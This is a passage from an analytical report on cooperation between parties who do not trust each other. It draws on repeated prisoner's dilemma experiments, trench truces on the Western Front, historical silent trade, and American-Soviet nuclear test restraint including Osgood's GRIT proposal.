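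Some people don't fit this account. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played the repeated dilemma against robots, and some showed a persistent bias towards cooperation that was associated with personality rather than reasoning ability. A robot has no character to trust or feelings to consider, so these people may have had a habit of cooperating. Such a habit would help two strangers start cooperating, but it is no basis for predicting what a hostile government will do.

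### Moves that go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied what happens when players cannot tell cheating from accident. At a Harvard laboratory, 384 subjects played games that continued after each round with probability 7/8. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the version. In the main experiment, the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players saw their partner's resulting move, but the computer told them about a reversal only when the move was their own.

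Subjects cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds when cooperation was worth 3 to the partner, too little to sustain it, and in 49 to 61 per cent when it was worth more. The experimenters also varied the error rate in the version worth 8. Subjects cooperated in 78 per cent of rounds when there were no errors, 82 per cent when one move in sixteen was an error and 59 per cent when one in eight was. Only the higher error rate measurably reduced cooperation.

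Players were slower to retaliate when moves could go wrong by accident. In the version worth 8, they kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 66 per cent of the time when one move in eight went wrong, compared with 42 per cent when none did. Many explained afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error.

To find out which strategies paid, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated how many subjects used each one and simulated how it would do against that mixture. These are the results for the version worth 8, with one error in eight:

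| Strategy | Expected earnings, in units |
|---|---|
| Tit for two tats (defect only after two defections in a row) | 29.7 |
| Tit for tat | 29.0 |
| Always cooperate | 28.1 |
| Permanent retaliation after one defection | 24.0 |
| Always defect | 21.0 |

Permanent retaliation earned about a fifth less than the best strategy, for the same reason it did badly in Axelrod's tournaments. Waiting for a second defection before retaliating earned only about 2 per cent more than ordinary tit for tat. The advantage also depended on the payoffs. When cooperation was worth 4, the most profitable strategy in use retaliated permanently, but only after two bad rounds in a row. When it was worth 3, constant defection earned the most.

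Lenient players can also be exploited. Someone who alternates between defection and cooperation against a player using tit for two tats will avoid punishment unless an error occurs. In the version worth 8, a player who defected once at the start and then played tit for two tats would have earned very slightly more than the best strategy in the table, but the experimenters found nobody who did this. Leniency did well against students who did not look for ways to exploit it, but a government should expect a rival's analysts to look for them.

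Some players never learned that cooperation was profitable. In the version worth 8, 16 per cent of subjects defected in more than 85 per cent of all rounds. Meeting a partner who cooperated in the first round did not make these players more cooperative with their next partner. Someone who always defects because they expect everyone else to defect gets little evidence against that expectation.

### From students to governments

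These experiments are better evidence of what raises cooperation than of how much people will cooperate. The survey found that longer futures, larger rewards and smaller losses from being cheated each raised cooperation across different laboratories, instructions and groups of subjects. Dal Bó and Fréchette advise caution about the exact value of δ, because subjects may have their own ideas about how long a session will last.

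The stakes were tiny. A New York student who cooperated with a defector lost 13 points, or about 8 cents, compared with mutual defection, and could start again with somebody new a few minutes later. The payoffs stayed the same from round to round, so no player could use the gains from defecting to weaken the other. Students could see their partner's payoffs on the screen, whereas governments cannot see their adversary's. It is also easier to believe that a fellow student has a 16 per cent chance of reciprocating than to believe the same of an enemy.

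Experience may be the largest difference between laboratory players and rival governments. Using payoffs from a 1970s experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation by 14 percentage points in the first game and by 61 in the fifteenth. Two governments that face each other over a new weapon are in something like their first game, and they may never gain the experience that laboratory players have by their fifteenth.

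Governments, however, employ people to study the situation before they act, which may replace some of the practice that students needed. In an experiment by Proto and colleagues (2014), groups with higher and lower scores on an intelligence test behaved alike in their first game when δ was high, but the higher-scoring groups then learned to cooperate. Neither result shows how a cabinet under pressure from its own army or voters would choose, since each student decided alone.

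### Whether incentives build trust or displace it

Players who cooperate for gain might come to trust each other, or they might learn only that the incentives work. Toshio Yamagishi, who drew the distinction between trust and assurance, studied this problem in the 1980s with students in small groups. Each student could keep some money or contribute it for the group's benefit. When free riders went unpunished, students who had expressed little trust in other people contributed less than trusting students. But they paid more towards a system for fining the least cooperative member, and they contributed more themselves when the penalties were strong, so enforcement made up for their lack of trust.

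In experiments by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan (2002), binding contracts produced cooperation but did little for trust once the contracts were gone. The researchers argue that people credit the contract, rather than the partner, for good behaviour under it. Keeping an unenforceable promise is better evidence that the partner can be trusted, because the partner was free to cheat. According to *Doing Away with Lawyers*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review report on the research, such informal promises set norms of behaviour while letting each party infer that the other's motives are good.

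Other experiments suggest that enforcement can even reduce cooperation. Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* cites a series of studies in which devices for enforcing cooperation undermined people's own motivation to cooperate. This matters less for two enemies who would otherwise be fighting, because they have less of that motivation to lose.

Research on companies is divided. Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, notes that firms often use contracts and personal relationships together, which makes it hard to say how each affects the other. Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger found that contracts support trust rather than displace it, according to the WashU report *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*. This is nearly the opposite of Malhotra and Murnighan's conclusion. The difference may arise because a contract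 between companies sets out who does what as well as setting penalties, so the partners have fewer misunderstandings and more chances to learn about each other, whereas a laboratory contract can be little more than a constraint.

A treaty between enemies resembles, in some ways, both the non-binding and the binding contracts in Malhotra and Murnighan's experiments. No court can enforce it, so a government that keeps it could have chosen otherwise, and its rival may learn something from that. But if the rival has inspectors on the ground and can credibly threaten to retaliate, compliance may show only that the threat is working. After decades of compliance under close inspection, each side could then understand the other's incentives well but know almost nothing about what it would do unobserved.

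## Truces between trenches on the Western Front, 1914–1918

Between the major battles of the First World War, many British, French and German soldiers kept informal truces with the enemy opposite, a practice known as "live and let live". They risked their lives, rather than the few cents at stake in laboratory games, and their commanders had ordered them to kill. The British sociologist Tony Ashworth described the truces in a 1968 paper and in his book *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980). Robert Axelrod based a chapter of *The Evolution of Cooperation* on the book, and the truces became the most famous historical example of his theory.

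Ashworth worked from diaries, letters and memoirs, with material from nearly all of the 57 British divisions and some French and German sources. According to the synopsis of Pan Macmillan's *Trench Warfare 1914-18*, soldiers spent 90 per cent of their time in combat on small-scale fighting, where they had choices that a large battle did not allow.

### How restraint began

The first months of the war were mobile and very bloody. Once the lines settled, the same units faced each other for long periods across 100 to 400 yards of open ground. Both sides brought up food after dark. Nobody had proposed a truce, but in November 1914 a non-commissioned officer noticed that the front had been quiet at that hour for a couple of nights, and that his ration parties had begun to laugh and talk on their way back. Heavy rain also made attacks almost impossible, and the quiet sometimes continued after the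 rain stopped.

Some units made agreements by shouting or signalling. In one sector, both sides reserved the hour from eight to nine in the morning for "private business", and snipers did not fire at certain places marked with a flag. Commanders could easily stop these agreements. They court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions, and spoken truces became rare.

Tacit truces were harder to stop. In the summer of 1915 a soldier observed that his side could easily shell the road behind the German trenches, which was crowded with ration wagons and water carts, but that the Germans would then shell his side's supplies. He could predict this without knowing any Germans, because he needed rations too.

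*Why Blackadder Goes Forth could have been a lot funnier* (2013) reproduces other examples from Ashworth's 1968 paper, *The Sociology of Trench Warfare*. Patrols that met at night pretended not to see each other. Men came out in daylight to cut the grass in front of their trenches or to fetch game they had shot between the lines. Where French and German positions were less than ten yards apart, a Frenchman with orders to throw bombs would agree with his German counterpart to throw them to either side of the trench.

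Soldiers could also make their fire harmless by making it predictable. German gunners in one sector kept so strictly to the same targets, times and number of rounds that a British colonel knew where the next shell would fall, and at what minute. Elsewhere the British fired an "evening gun" at seven o'clock, always at the same spot, and some Germans crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. To headquarters this sounded like fighting, but the men opposite understood, without any go-between, that nobody meant to hurt them.

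### The Christmas truce

Soldiers made the Christmas truce of 1914 themselves, after governments had failed to agree on a truce proposed by the Pope. The Long, Long Trail's *Legends, myths and realities* quotes a report in *The Times* that Russia had refused. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare*, the two sides sang carols, met between the lines, exchanged food and souvenirs and played short games of football. Jones writes in *Understanding the 1914 Christmas Truce* that they also helped to bury each other's dead. He calls the event "utterly atypical", although British and German soldiers in Flanders barely fired a shot for several days or even weeks.

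*The Christmas Truce* (Crocker, 2016) attributes the truce partly to the soldiers' professionalism and the conditions of static trench warfare. It finds no defiance in sources from the time, although people often remember the truce as a protest against the war. Static trench warfare also produced the tacit truces, and *Peace in the Midst of Hell* (DeSantis) treats the Christmas truce as a step towards them. But it cannot have been their only origin, because soldiers were already leaving ration parties alone in November.

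The Christmas truce is weak evidence that enemies can cooperate without good will. The men met, talked and shared a religious holiday, so they could judge each other as people. The tacit truces are a better test because most of the men who kept them knew the enemy only by how he fired.

### How soldiers enforced the truces

German snipers sometimes fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, and artillery would land a few accurate shells where they did no damage. Axelrod interprets both as warnings that the side firing was holding back by choice and could retaliate. The British account of the snipers records only that the Germans "amused themselves" in this way. The snipers may not have intended a warning, but anyone watching could have taken it as one.

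Retaliation was often heavier than the offence. A single rifle grenade could kill eight or nine men if it fell into a trench. One British soldier wrote that his unit never used them unless the Germans became particularly noisy, because the Germans sent back three for every one. Under tit for tat, they would have sent back one. If each side had tripled the other's last volley, one grenade would have led to three, then nine, then 27. Axelrod suggests that such exchanges usually died out because the side that had started one accepted the heavier reply, and because many shots missed. The first explanation works only if both sides agreed on who had started the exchange.

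Breaches of the truces were still common. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*, argues that they contradict Axelrod's account, because if both sides play tit for tat, neither should defect first. The objection would hold if each battalion had been a single player with full control of its weapons, but each side had hotheads it could not always restrain, and the infantry did not command the artillery.

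Truces were harder to secure with the artillery, because gunners sat well behind the line, where enemy infantry could hardly touch them, and so gained less from a truce. Infantrymen gave delicacies to the artillery's forward observers and asked them not to start trouble. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015), drawing on Ashworth's book, describes another method. When German gunners shelled a British trench, British gunners would shell the German infantry, who then pressed their own gunners to stop. This was more effective than firing at the distant German guns.

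A truce could also survive the rotation of troops. About every eight days, a battalion in the trenches changed places with one billeted behind it. The departing battalion could have fired freely on its last night and left its replacement to face the retaliation, but it could expect to return to the same trenches. The men going out explained the local understandings to the men coming in. Sometimes a single piece of advice was enough: "Mr. Bosche ain't a bad fellow. You leave 'im alone; 'e'll leave you alone."

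### How common the truces were

For the 1968 paper, Ashworth studied two British battalions from 1915 to 1918. Outside major offensives, he classed 35 to 50 per cent of their sectors as quiet and 20 to 25 per cent as active, and could not classify the rest. For the book, he used a wider range of archives and concluded that truces existed about a quarter of the time.

The later figure is based on broader evidence, but both are uncertain. The soldiers were trying to make quiet sectors look active, so official records may have missed some truces. In other sectors, both sides may have been quiet simply because they were tired or short of shells.

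On either estimate, many units that faced each other for weeks did not cooperate, so the prospect of further encounters was not enough to produce a truce. Northcott and Alexandrova think this is a serious failure of Axelrod's explanation, which does not predict where truces would arise. Game theory allows for either outcome, since constant fighting is also stable. Ashworth attributes the difference partly to the soldiers themselves. Truces arose overwhelmingly between ordinary units, while elite units, which had different attitudes and incentives, seldom joined in.

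Northcott and Alexandrova also argue that the prisoner's dilemma adds nothing to Ashworth's history, because the soldiers understood reciprocity well and wrote about it. Their objection is to the model as an explanation, and it supports the simpler claim that soldiers restrained themselves because they expected the enemy to respond in kind.

### Whether soldiers gained by shooting

The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *Methodology as ideology* (2008) that the soldiers were not generally in a prisoner's dilemma, and that they held their fire because doing so immediately reduced their risk. A man who rises to fire makes himself a target, so the natural thing is to keep his head down. The political scientist Joanne Gowa had criticised Axelrod's analysis on similar grounds in 1986, as Gelman acknowledged in *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* (2010).

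Three quantities are enough to compare the two views. Let g be what a unit gains by weakening the enemy before the next battle, e the risk its men take when they expose themselves to shoot, and h the harm they suffer when the enemy shoots at them. A quiet front has a payoff of zero. Neither Axelrod nor Gelman gives figures, so the numbers below are only illustrations.

| Your unit | The enemy | Payoff to you | Axelrod's view (g = 3, e = 1, h = 4) | Gelman's view (g = 1, e = 3, h = 4) |
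|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds fire | Holds fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shoots | Holds fire | g − e | 2 | −2 |
| Shoots | Shoots | g − e − h | −2 | −6 |
| Holds fire | Shoots | −h | −4 | −4 |

The dispute is about whether g is larger than e. Axelrod says that weakening the enemy helps a unit survive if a major battle comes, so shooting is better in the short run. In his column, shooting gains 2 points whatever the enemy does, but both sides are worse off if both shoot than if both hold back. Restraint then depends on the threat of retaliation, and is worthwhile if δ is at least (g − e)/h, or 0.5 here. Each side has to believe that the other wants quiet, will retaliate if the truce is broken and can control its men, which is what this report earlier called reliance on the other's incentives.

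In Gelman's column, a unit that shoots loses 2 points whatever the enemy does. It will therefore hold its fire even against an enemy who keeps shooting, and doesn't need to predict what the enemy will do. It relies only on its own payoff, the least demanding grade of reliance. If this is right, the two sides in the quiet sectors were avoiding danger separately, which is not much of an example of cooperation.

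The disagreement comes partly from the choice of player. Axelrod treats each battalion of about a thousand men as one player. The whole battalion shares any advantage from a weaker enemy, but the man who fires bears the danger of firing, so shooting can benefit a battalion and still be foolish for each soldier in it. Even for the battalion, the advantage may have been small. Axelrod notes that replacements kept units going after heavy losses, so killing a few Germans in a quiet month might have made little difference to a later battle.

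Colonel S. L. A. Marshall estimated that only a quarter of American soldiers in a position to fire in the Second World War did so. Gelman and Basbøll (2014) say in *When do stories work* that he may have fabricated this finding, so it is weak evidence.

The soldiers' explanations suggest that their reasons for holding fire varied with the weapon. Gelman's account is convincing for rifle fire from a trench, but less so for guns shelling a supply road from miles away, because the gunners exposed themselves to little danger. The soldier who wrote about the ration wagons and the one who wrote about rifle grenades both gave retaliation as the reason for restraint. For these weapons, Axelrod's account is closer to what the men said.

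### Feelings towards the enemy

Long truces changed how some soldiers regarded the men opposite. A British officer recalled that his men and a Saxon unit were standing on their parapets when a salvo of shells arrived, hurting nobody. A German climbed back up, apologised, said he hoped there were no injuries and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery".

Axelrod sees moral regret in this apology, and thinks that sustained cooperation made the two sides care about each other's welfare. The apology was also useful, since it gave the British a reason not to retaliate against the Saxon infantry. Ashworth has broader and stronger evidence that soldiers came to regard the enemy as fellow sufferers and their own staff officers as their opponents. The men at the ration dumps in November 1914 had started cooperating without this fellow feeling. If Ashworth is right, cooperation for gain later produced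 some, which may then have helped the truces to last.

### Commanders and raids

Truces benefited the soldiers but worked against their generals' strategy. Senior officers on both sides thought truces damaged morale and believed that only constant attack would win the war. The Allies also expected Germany to run out of men first, so they counted even equal losses as progress, and a sector where nobody died contributed nothing to this plan. Soldiers therefore had to deceive their superiors to cooperate with the enemy.

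Headquarters could enforce only the orders it could check. It could see whether men left their trenches in a major attack, but from a distance it could hardly tell whether a rifleman was aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no man's land.

Raids ended this kind of pretence. Headquarters ordered parties of ten to two hundred men to enter the enemy's trenches and kill or capture the men there. Commanders could check the result by the prisoners taken in a successful raid or the casualties suffered in a failed one. According to Axelrod, the British high command first wanted raids to show the French that it was doing its share, and also expected them to improve morale and wear down the enemy. It did not introduce them in order to stop the truces.

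Gelman's view and Axelrod's are easier to reconcile if the payoffs include punishment by commanders. Gelman and Basbøll say that officers had to change the soldiers' incentives to make them fight. Let f be the punishment that a unit avoids by attacking. With the numbers in Gelman's column, if f is more than 2, attacking is the better choice in the short run, and the commanders have created a prisoner's dilemma for the soldiers. If f reaches 6, no δ below 1 can sustain restraint. The men could avoid punishment without hurting anyone while harmless fire satisfied headquarters, but not once headquarters demanded prisoners or casualties.

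Some soldiers foresaw what raids would do. One wrote a short story, which Ashworth retells, about a British unit ordered to bring back a prisoner or a corpse. A soldier crosses to the German trench and offers money and a stray dog to anyone willing to be captured. The Germans refuse, but hand over the body of a man who has just died, on condition that the British bury him decently. Axelrod observes that real units could not make such exchanges, either of living men or of bodies.

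After a raid, the victims could not tell whether more would follow, and the raiders did not know when or where the reply would come. Headquarters could also order the reply, so the men in the trenches could no longer keep it small. Ashworth says that raiding replaced trust with mistrust, and he also blames the tunnels that each side dug under the other's trenches. Axelrod adds that raids aroused hatred and a desire to avenge dead comrades, which led to more killing. The truces failed because the men who had kept them could no longer decide how to use their weapons, though many would still have preferred a quiet front.

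## Silent trade: exchange between parties who never meet

In silent trade, which some scholars call dumb barter, two groups exchange goods without talking and, in most accounts, without seeing each other. Soldiers who kept tacit truces did not need to talk to the enemy either, but they could hear enemy fire and sometimes see the soldiers on the other side.

The oldest description of silent trade, nearly 2,500 years old, is in the *Histories* (1920 translation) of the Greek historian Herodotus. He repeats a story that Carthaginian traders told about a people on the African coast beyond the Strait of Gibraltar. The Carthaginians lay their cargo along the beach, return to their ships and light a smoky fire. The local people see the smoke, put down gold and withdraw. The Carthaginians then come ashore, and if they think the gold is enough, they take it and sail away. Otherwise they go back aboard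 and wait while the local people add more. According to the Carthaginians, neither side cheats. The Carthaginians don't touch the gold until it matches the value of the cargo, and the local people don't touch the cargo until the gold has been taken.

In *Dumb Barter*, Faure treats silent trade as a method of negotiation in which each side makes offers by adding or removing goods.

### What each side could steal

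Only one party is on the beach at a time, and it could take everything there. When the Carthaginians first return to their ships, they leave their whole cargo unguarded. The local people, who have risked nothing yet, could carry it off without paying.

Once the local people lay down gold and withdraw, the Carthaginians could load both the gold and the cargo and leave. If the Carthaginians find the offer too low and go back aboard, the cargo is at risk again, because the local people could take it along with their own gold. Every round of haggling therefore creates another chance for theft. The danger ends when the Carthaginians take the gold and leave the cargo behind.

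A victim of theft discovers it on returning to the beach, and can punish the thief without fighting by never trading there again. Suppose a cargo costs the Carthaginians 30 and is worth 80 to the local people. The gold costs the local people 20 in labour and is worth 70 in Carthage, and each voyage costs the Carthaginians 10. An honest exchange leaves the Carthaginians 30 better off and the local people 60 better off.

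If the local people stole the cargo, they would gain 80 instead of 60 that season but lose 60 in every later season. The threshold for permanent retaliation given earlier implies that they do at least as well by trading honestly if δ, here the weight they give next season's trade relative to this season's, is at least 0.25. Carthaginians who took the gold and reloaded the cargo would gain 60 instead of 30, so the threshold for them is 0.5.

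Harrison (2022), in *History as Contagion*, asks what stops the Carthaginians from waiting until they have an absurd amount of gold. One answer is that a higher price gives the local people more reason to steal. The next table shows this for three prices, assuming gold is worth three and a half times as much in Carthage as it costs the local people.

| Cost of the gold to the local people | Local people's gain per season | Lowest δ at which they stay honest | Carthaginians' gain per season | Lowest δ at which they stay honest |
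|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 0.25 | 30 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.23 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.75 | 170 | 0.15 |

At the highest price, the local people would save 60 by stealing and give up only 20 a season. At the lowest price, the Carthaginians are more likely to steal than the local people are. The local people could also take back their gold and leave. Herodotus does not mention this, but the fourteenth-century traveller Ibn Battuta heard of a silent fur trade in the far north in which the inhabitants sometimes took back their furs.

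On a first voyage, the Carthaginians do not know whether the local people will pay. A theft would cost them 40, including the cost of the voyage. At the lowest price and a δ of 0.75, honest trade is worth 120 to them over time, so the voyage is worthwhile if they think payment is at least 25 per cent likely. If they could make only one voyage, they would have to think payment at least 57 per cent likely. They would also have to rely on the local people's honesty, since the local people would lose no future trade by stealing.

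Traders can reduce their risk by landing only a few goods at a time. Harrison quotes an account from P. J. Hamilton Grierson's 1903 book on silent trade, in which merchants in southern Timor put small quantities on the beach at a time. The Timorese came down while the merchants were there, pointed to what they wanted, and ran into the jungle with it as soon as an offer seemed good enough.

### The West African reports

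It is uncertain how often anyone traded this way. The historian Paulo Fernando de Moraes Farias argued in a 1974 article that the West African accounts combine a myth with evidence of ordinary trade through brokers. The revised Portuguese version, *Comércio mudo* (Farias 2020), also cites an earlier critic, Lars Sundström, for the finding that there is no first-hand account of silent trade.

The Arab geographers al-Masʿūdī and Yāqūt, who wrote in the tenth and thirteenth centuries, never visited West Africa. Al-ʿUmarī, writing in the 1340s, had better sources because he could interview people in Cairo who had known Mansa Musa, the ruler of Mali. Musa had told them much about gold but apparently nothing about silent trade. Al-ʿUmarī got that story from a man from Almería in Spain who does not seem to have visited Mali. A century later the Venetian Ca da Mosto heard it from informants, mostly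 Arabs and Moors, who also said that the gold sellers needed salt to stop their enormous lips from rotting.

Writers with better information describe more ordinary dealings. In Ibn Battuta's account of Mali in 1352 and 1353, a group of gold producers visits the royal court with their chief, although some historians now doubt that Ibn Battuta went there. In 1578 André Álvares d'Almada, an officer from the Cape Verde islands, asked gold merchants at a market on the Gambia where they traded. He described their fine scales, brass weights and caravans with more than a thousand archers, but did not mention silent trade.

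The merchants also had a reason to mislead outsiders. Valentim Fernandes wrote in 1507 that the Wangara, West African gold traders, told the story of silent trade to protect their monopoly, and Farias is inclined to believe him.

Farias doubts Herodotus's story too, because the Carthaginians were secretive about trade and would hardly have revealed their least-known source of precious metal. This objection is less convincing, since the story reveals very little. According to Harrison, scholars have placed the beach anywhere from Morocco to Ghana. But Harrison also points out that the Carthaginians themselves claimed the dealing was fair, and they had an obvious interest in saying so.

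Several of the accounts include go-betweens, who would have no role in a truly silent trade. Yāqūt's merchants first stop in the medieval kingdom of Ghana to hire brokers and men who can tell good wares from bad. They then beat drums to announce themselves, lay out their goods and withdraw by one stage of travel, much as in Herodotus. Farias complains that historians who quoted the passage always ignored the lines about the hiring. In Samuel Brun's account of the Gold Coast, published in 1624, visiting merchants send a local man to tell the king that they want to trade, and people from the border carry the goods and gold to and from a hut.

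Germain Mouette's version, published in 1683 and based on Moroccan informants' reports, has even more supervision. Soldiers watch the exchange, and an official lists the traders' names and goods. The soldiers collect a tax in gold and salt, and their commander punishes anyone who causes trouble. If this is accurate, the traders had an enforcer, as Hobbes thought they needed, and did not rely only on each other's wish to trade again.

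The story may have encouraged trade even where it was false. Farias suggests that it helped persuade North African Muslims to cross the Sahara, because it led them to believe that honest exchange was possible even with people they imagined as lawless and violent. In the example above, such a story would raise the Carthaginians' estimate of their chance of being paid. People have also adapted the story to new circumstances. Harrison retells a version that the Igala of Nigeria told the researcher Roger Blench. In it, people with tails make cars and refrigerators and sell them to Europeans for salt, and they hide their tails by sitting over holes in the marketplace.

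### Hunters and their neighbours

A second group of reports concerns hunter-gatherers and the farmers or traders who lived near them. The anthropologist James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza of Tanzania, collected these reports in *Silent trade with outsiders* (Woodburn 2016), which he wrote in 1988. He leaves the long-distance cases to John Price, whose 1980 article he considers important. Woodburn takes silent trade more seriously than Farias does, but admits that there is "scarcely a single eyewitness account" of it.

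Some of the reports proved unreliable when checked. An 1834 book described silent trade between the Malays and the Semang, hunter-gatherers of the Malay Peninsula, but in 1924 the ethnographer Paul Schebesta could not find any Semang who remembered it. In Central Africa, the Bahemba said the Bacwa Pygmies used to leave meat at the edge of the village and retreat. The Bacwa denied this and said the two groups had met and talked. On Luzon in the Philippines, lowland Christians told the missionary Morice Vanoverbergh about silent barter with the Negritos of the forest, but he himself saw Negritos coming to town to trade.

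Woodburn suspects that some witnesses thought the traders were avoiding each other when it was just more convenient not to meet. He compares this to concluding that English milkmen and their customers avoid each other, when in fact milkmen just deliver before their customers are awake.

The best evidence comes from people who said they had taken part. The Wanahoza, nomadic potters in the swamps of western Tanzania, arrived near a village in the dark, set out their pots where the paths met, wailed together and disappeared into the bush. Villagers took the pots they wanted and left food where each had stood. C. Macquarie, who described this trade in 1940, had heard of it before he met the Wanahoza. They confirmed it and said that nobody had ever swindled them. An old man of the Bafoto, a formerly hunting people in the Congo, told the missionary Gustaaf Hulstaert in 1939 that his people had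 cut bananas in the farmers' plantations and hung up game in exchange.

J. Warolus claimed in 1952 to have witnessed silent trade, but he saw only the result. Pygmies had stripped a Congolese village of its maize and bananas overnight and left three antelopes in the square. He watched the villagers fight over the meat.

The most reliable first-hand evidence is from Brazil, where the Villas Boas brothers hung beads and machetes in the forest for isolated, hostile groups, hoping they would leave something in return. The anthropologist Terence Turner confirmed to Woodburn that this method was widely known and genuine. But the brothers used it to make contact, and the silent exchanges were likely to stop once they had. The Brazilian case shows that people will leave goods for an enemy they have never met, but not that such an exchange can last for years.

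Woodburn nevertheless concludes that some of the lasting cases were probably real. Grierson had noticed that one party usually had much higher status than the other, and Woodburn doubts that writers copying Herodotus would so often have attributed the practice to hunters and their farming neighbours. The hunters also had good reasons to hide. Slave raiders threatened the Semang, and the Efe Pygmies said they traded silently with the Mangbetu out of fear of cannibalism and general suspicion. In a 2016 note, Woodburn adds that isolated groups had reason to fear infection.

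He accepts that farmers who despised their neighbours could have invented such stories to make them seem less human. That explanation does not fit the Wanahoza and the Bafoto, who told the stories about themselves.

### If the accounts are true

Threats enforced some of these exchanges. The ethnographer Emil Torday wrote that a villager who took a Pygmy hunter's meat without paying would die of a poisoned arrow within days. Robert Knox, a seventeenth-century captive in Sri Lanka, heard that the Veddas hung meat in a smith's shop at night with a leaf cut to the shape of the arrows they wanted, and later shot at the smith if he did not make them. The exchange may have been worthwhile for the smith only because refusing was dangerous.

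Where both sides were free to refuse, silent trade would be a clear case of cooperation without trust in the other's character. Each side can see what the other has put down before accepting the exchange, so neither has to verify a promise. Withdrawing also makes violence less likely, although Woodburn notes that one side could still ambush the other at the site. A hunter who feared slave traders could leave honey for them, risking the honey but not his freedom. In the laboratory games, players cooperated more when they stood to lose less from a partner's cheating, which suggests why limiting the possible loss matters.

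Woodburn thinks silent traders trust each other a little, because with no trust they would seldom leave their goods unattended, and with more they would trade face to face. But that trust can be a belief about the other side's incentives, namely that it wants to trade again. According to Ibn Battuta, the northern fur merchants did not even know whether their partners were men or genies.

Silent trade seems to have disappeared as relations or living conditions changed. The ethnographer Otto Reche reported in 1914 that the Hadza had once known only silent trade, but that their trade with the neighbouring Isanzu had grown markedly under peaceful conditions. Elsewhere, hunters lost the forests they could retreat into and came to depend on the farmers.

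Silent trade also suits only a few goods. Apart from the Veddas, who used leaves to show what they wanted, the traders had no easy way to ask for goods and had to choose from what was there. They also had to judge quality by eye. Food might be poisoned and clothing might carry disease, and by the time the buyer found out, the seller would be gone. The threat of ending the trade could deter a fault that appeared before the next exchange, but not one that took years to show or that the buyer might blame on something else. Even gold can be hard to judge by eye, which may be one reason Yāqūt's merchants hired experts in Ghana before they went to meet the gold's owners.

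## Unmatched promises: American and Soviet restraint without treaties, 1958–1992

Unlike silent traders, who could inspect the goods on the beach before accepting them, the United States and the Soviet Union could see only part of each other's nuclear weapons programmes. Yet several times they limited their own programmes without a treaty, through reciprocal unilateral steps, in which one side makes a concession and continues or extends it only if the other makes a similar one. No inspectors checked whether the two governments kept these promises, and either could stop keeping them without breaking a treaty.

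### The test moratorium, 1958–1961

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests on its own. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, this put Washington under great political pressure. The Soviet Union gave up little by stopping, because its scientists had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one. The Americans went ahead with their tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn.

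Some Americans doubted that Moscow had ever wanted a ban. Alexander Akalovsky, who took part in the talks for the United States, said in an oral history (ADST, 2016) that he thought Moscow had pressed for a permanent ban in 1957 because it knew Washington would refuse. Moscow also turned down an American offer to suspend tests for a year and see how things went.

The two governments nevertheless opened talks with Britain in Geneva in October 1958, and from early November none of the three tested for almost three years. They had not agreed on inspections. A chronology in Time records that Moscow had accepted on-site inspection in principle in June 1957 but would not say how many visits it would allow. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Moscow feared that inspectors might discover how far it had exaggerated its supply of deliverable nuclear weapons.

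Each side could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but might miss a small one underground, and neither could easily see the other preparing for new tests. A government that kept testing while its rival stopped would have improved its weapons and gained an advantage. If both stopped, they would have saved money and reduced the fallout. These are roughly the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma.

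The commitment weakened. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. Moscow promised not to resume unless the West did. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. By early 1961, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the question of whether to resume testing dominated arms control discussions in Washington.

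Moscow was the first to resume testing. It announced its decision on 30 August 1961 and began a long series of tests two days later, including one in October with an estimated yield of fifty megatons. The White House (1961) accused it of "utter disregard" for the world's desire to slow the arms race. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, replied that the West was threatening war over his proposal for a German peace treaty. *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, a retrospective news summary by Realtime1960s, quotes him as saying that his government had resumed testing "with an aching heart".

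This explanation is doubtful. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled that Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists of the decision on 10 July, two weeks before Kennedy announced a military build-up over Berlin. Berlin may still have been the reason, since Khrushchev had revived the crisis in June. Either way, testing had become more valuable to him, and there is little sign that he had trusted the Americans and then stopped. The end of the moratorium fits Axelrod's claim better than the rival view.

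The United States detected the Soviet breach immediately but could not match it for months. It set off a small underground explosion on 15 September but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. In Realtime1960s' *U.S. Resumes Atomic Testing with Underground Blast in Nevada*, Kennedy complains that Moscow had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation". In such a moratorium, the delay that matters starts when one side begins preparing in secret, which may be long before its first explosion.

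### Osgood's plan

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood published *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, which proposed a way for two hostile governments to start cooperating when each was waiting for the other to move first. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. An arms race is itself a series of unilateral steps, according to a quotation at the head of *Unilateral Initiatives*, and Osgood wanted to use such steps to reduce tension instead.

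One side announces a small concession in advance, explains that it is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to respond in some form. It then makes the concession on schedule, even if the other side has not agreed to respond. Its concessions must not weaken its ability to retaliate against an attack. An article from the Belfer Center explains that if the adversary makes a comparable concession, the first side can make a bigger one. If the adversary does nothing, the first side can reverse its concessions without major harm to its security.

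Tit for tat cannot end a feud of this kind. Under Osgood's plan, the side that moves first continues to make concessions for a considerable time, even if the other does not reciprocate at once or a crisis breaks out elsewhere. A cynical rival can collect several concessions without giving anything in return, so the early ones have to be small.

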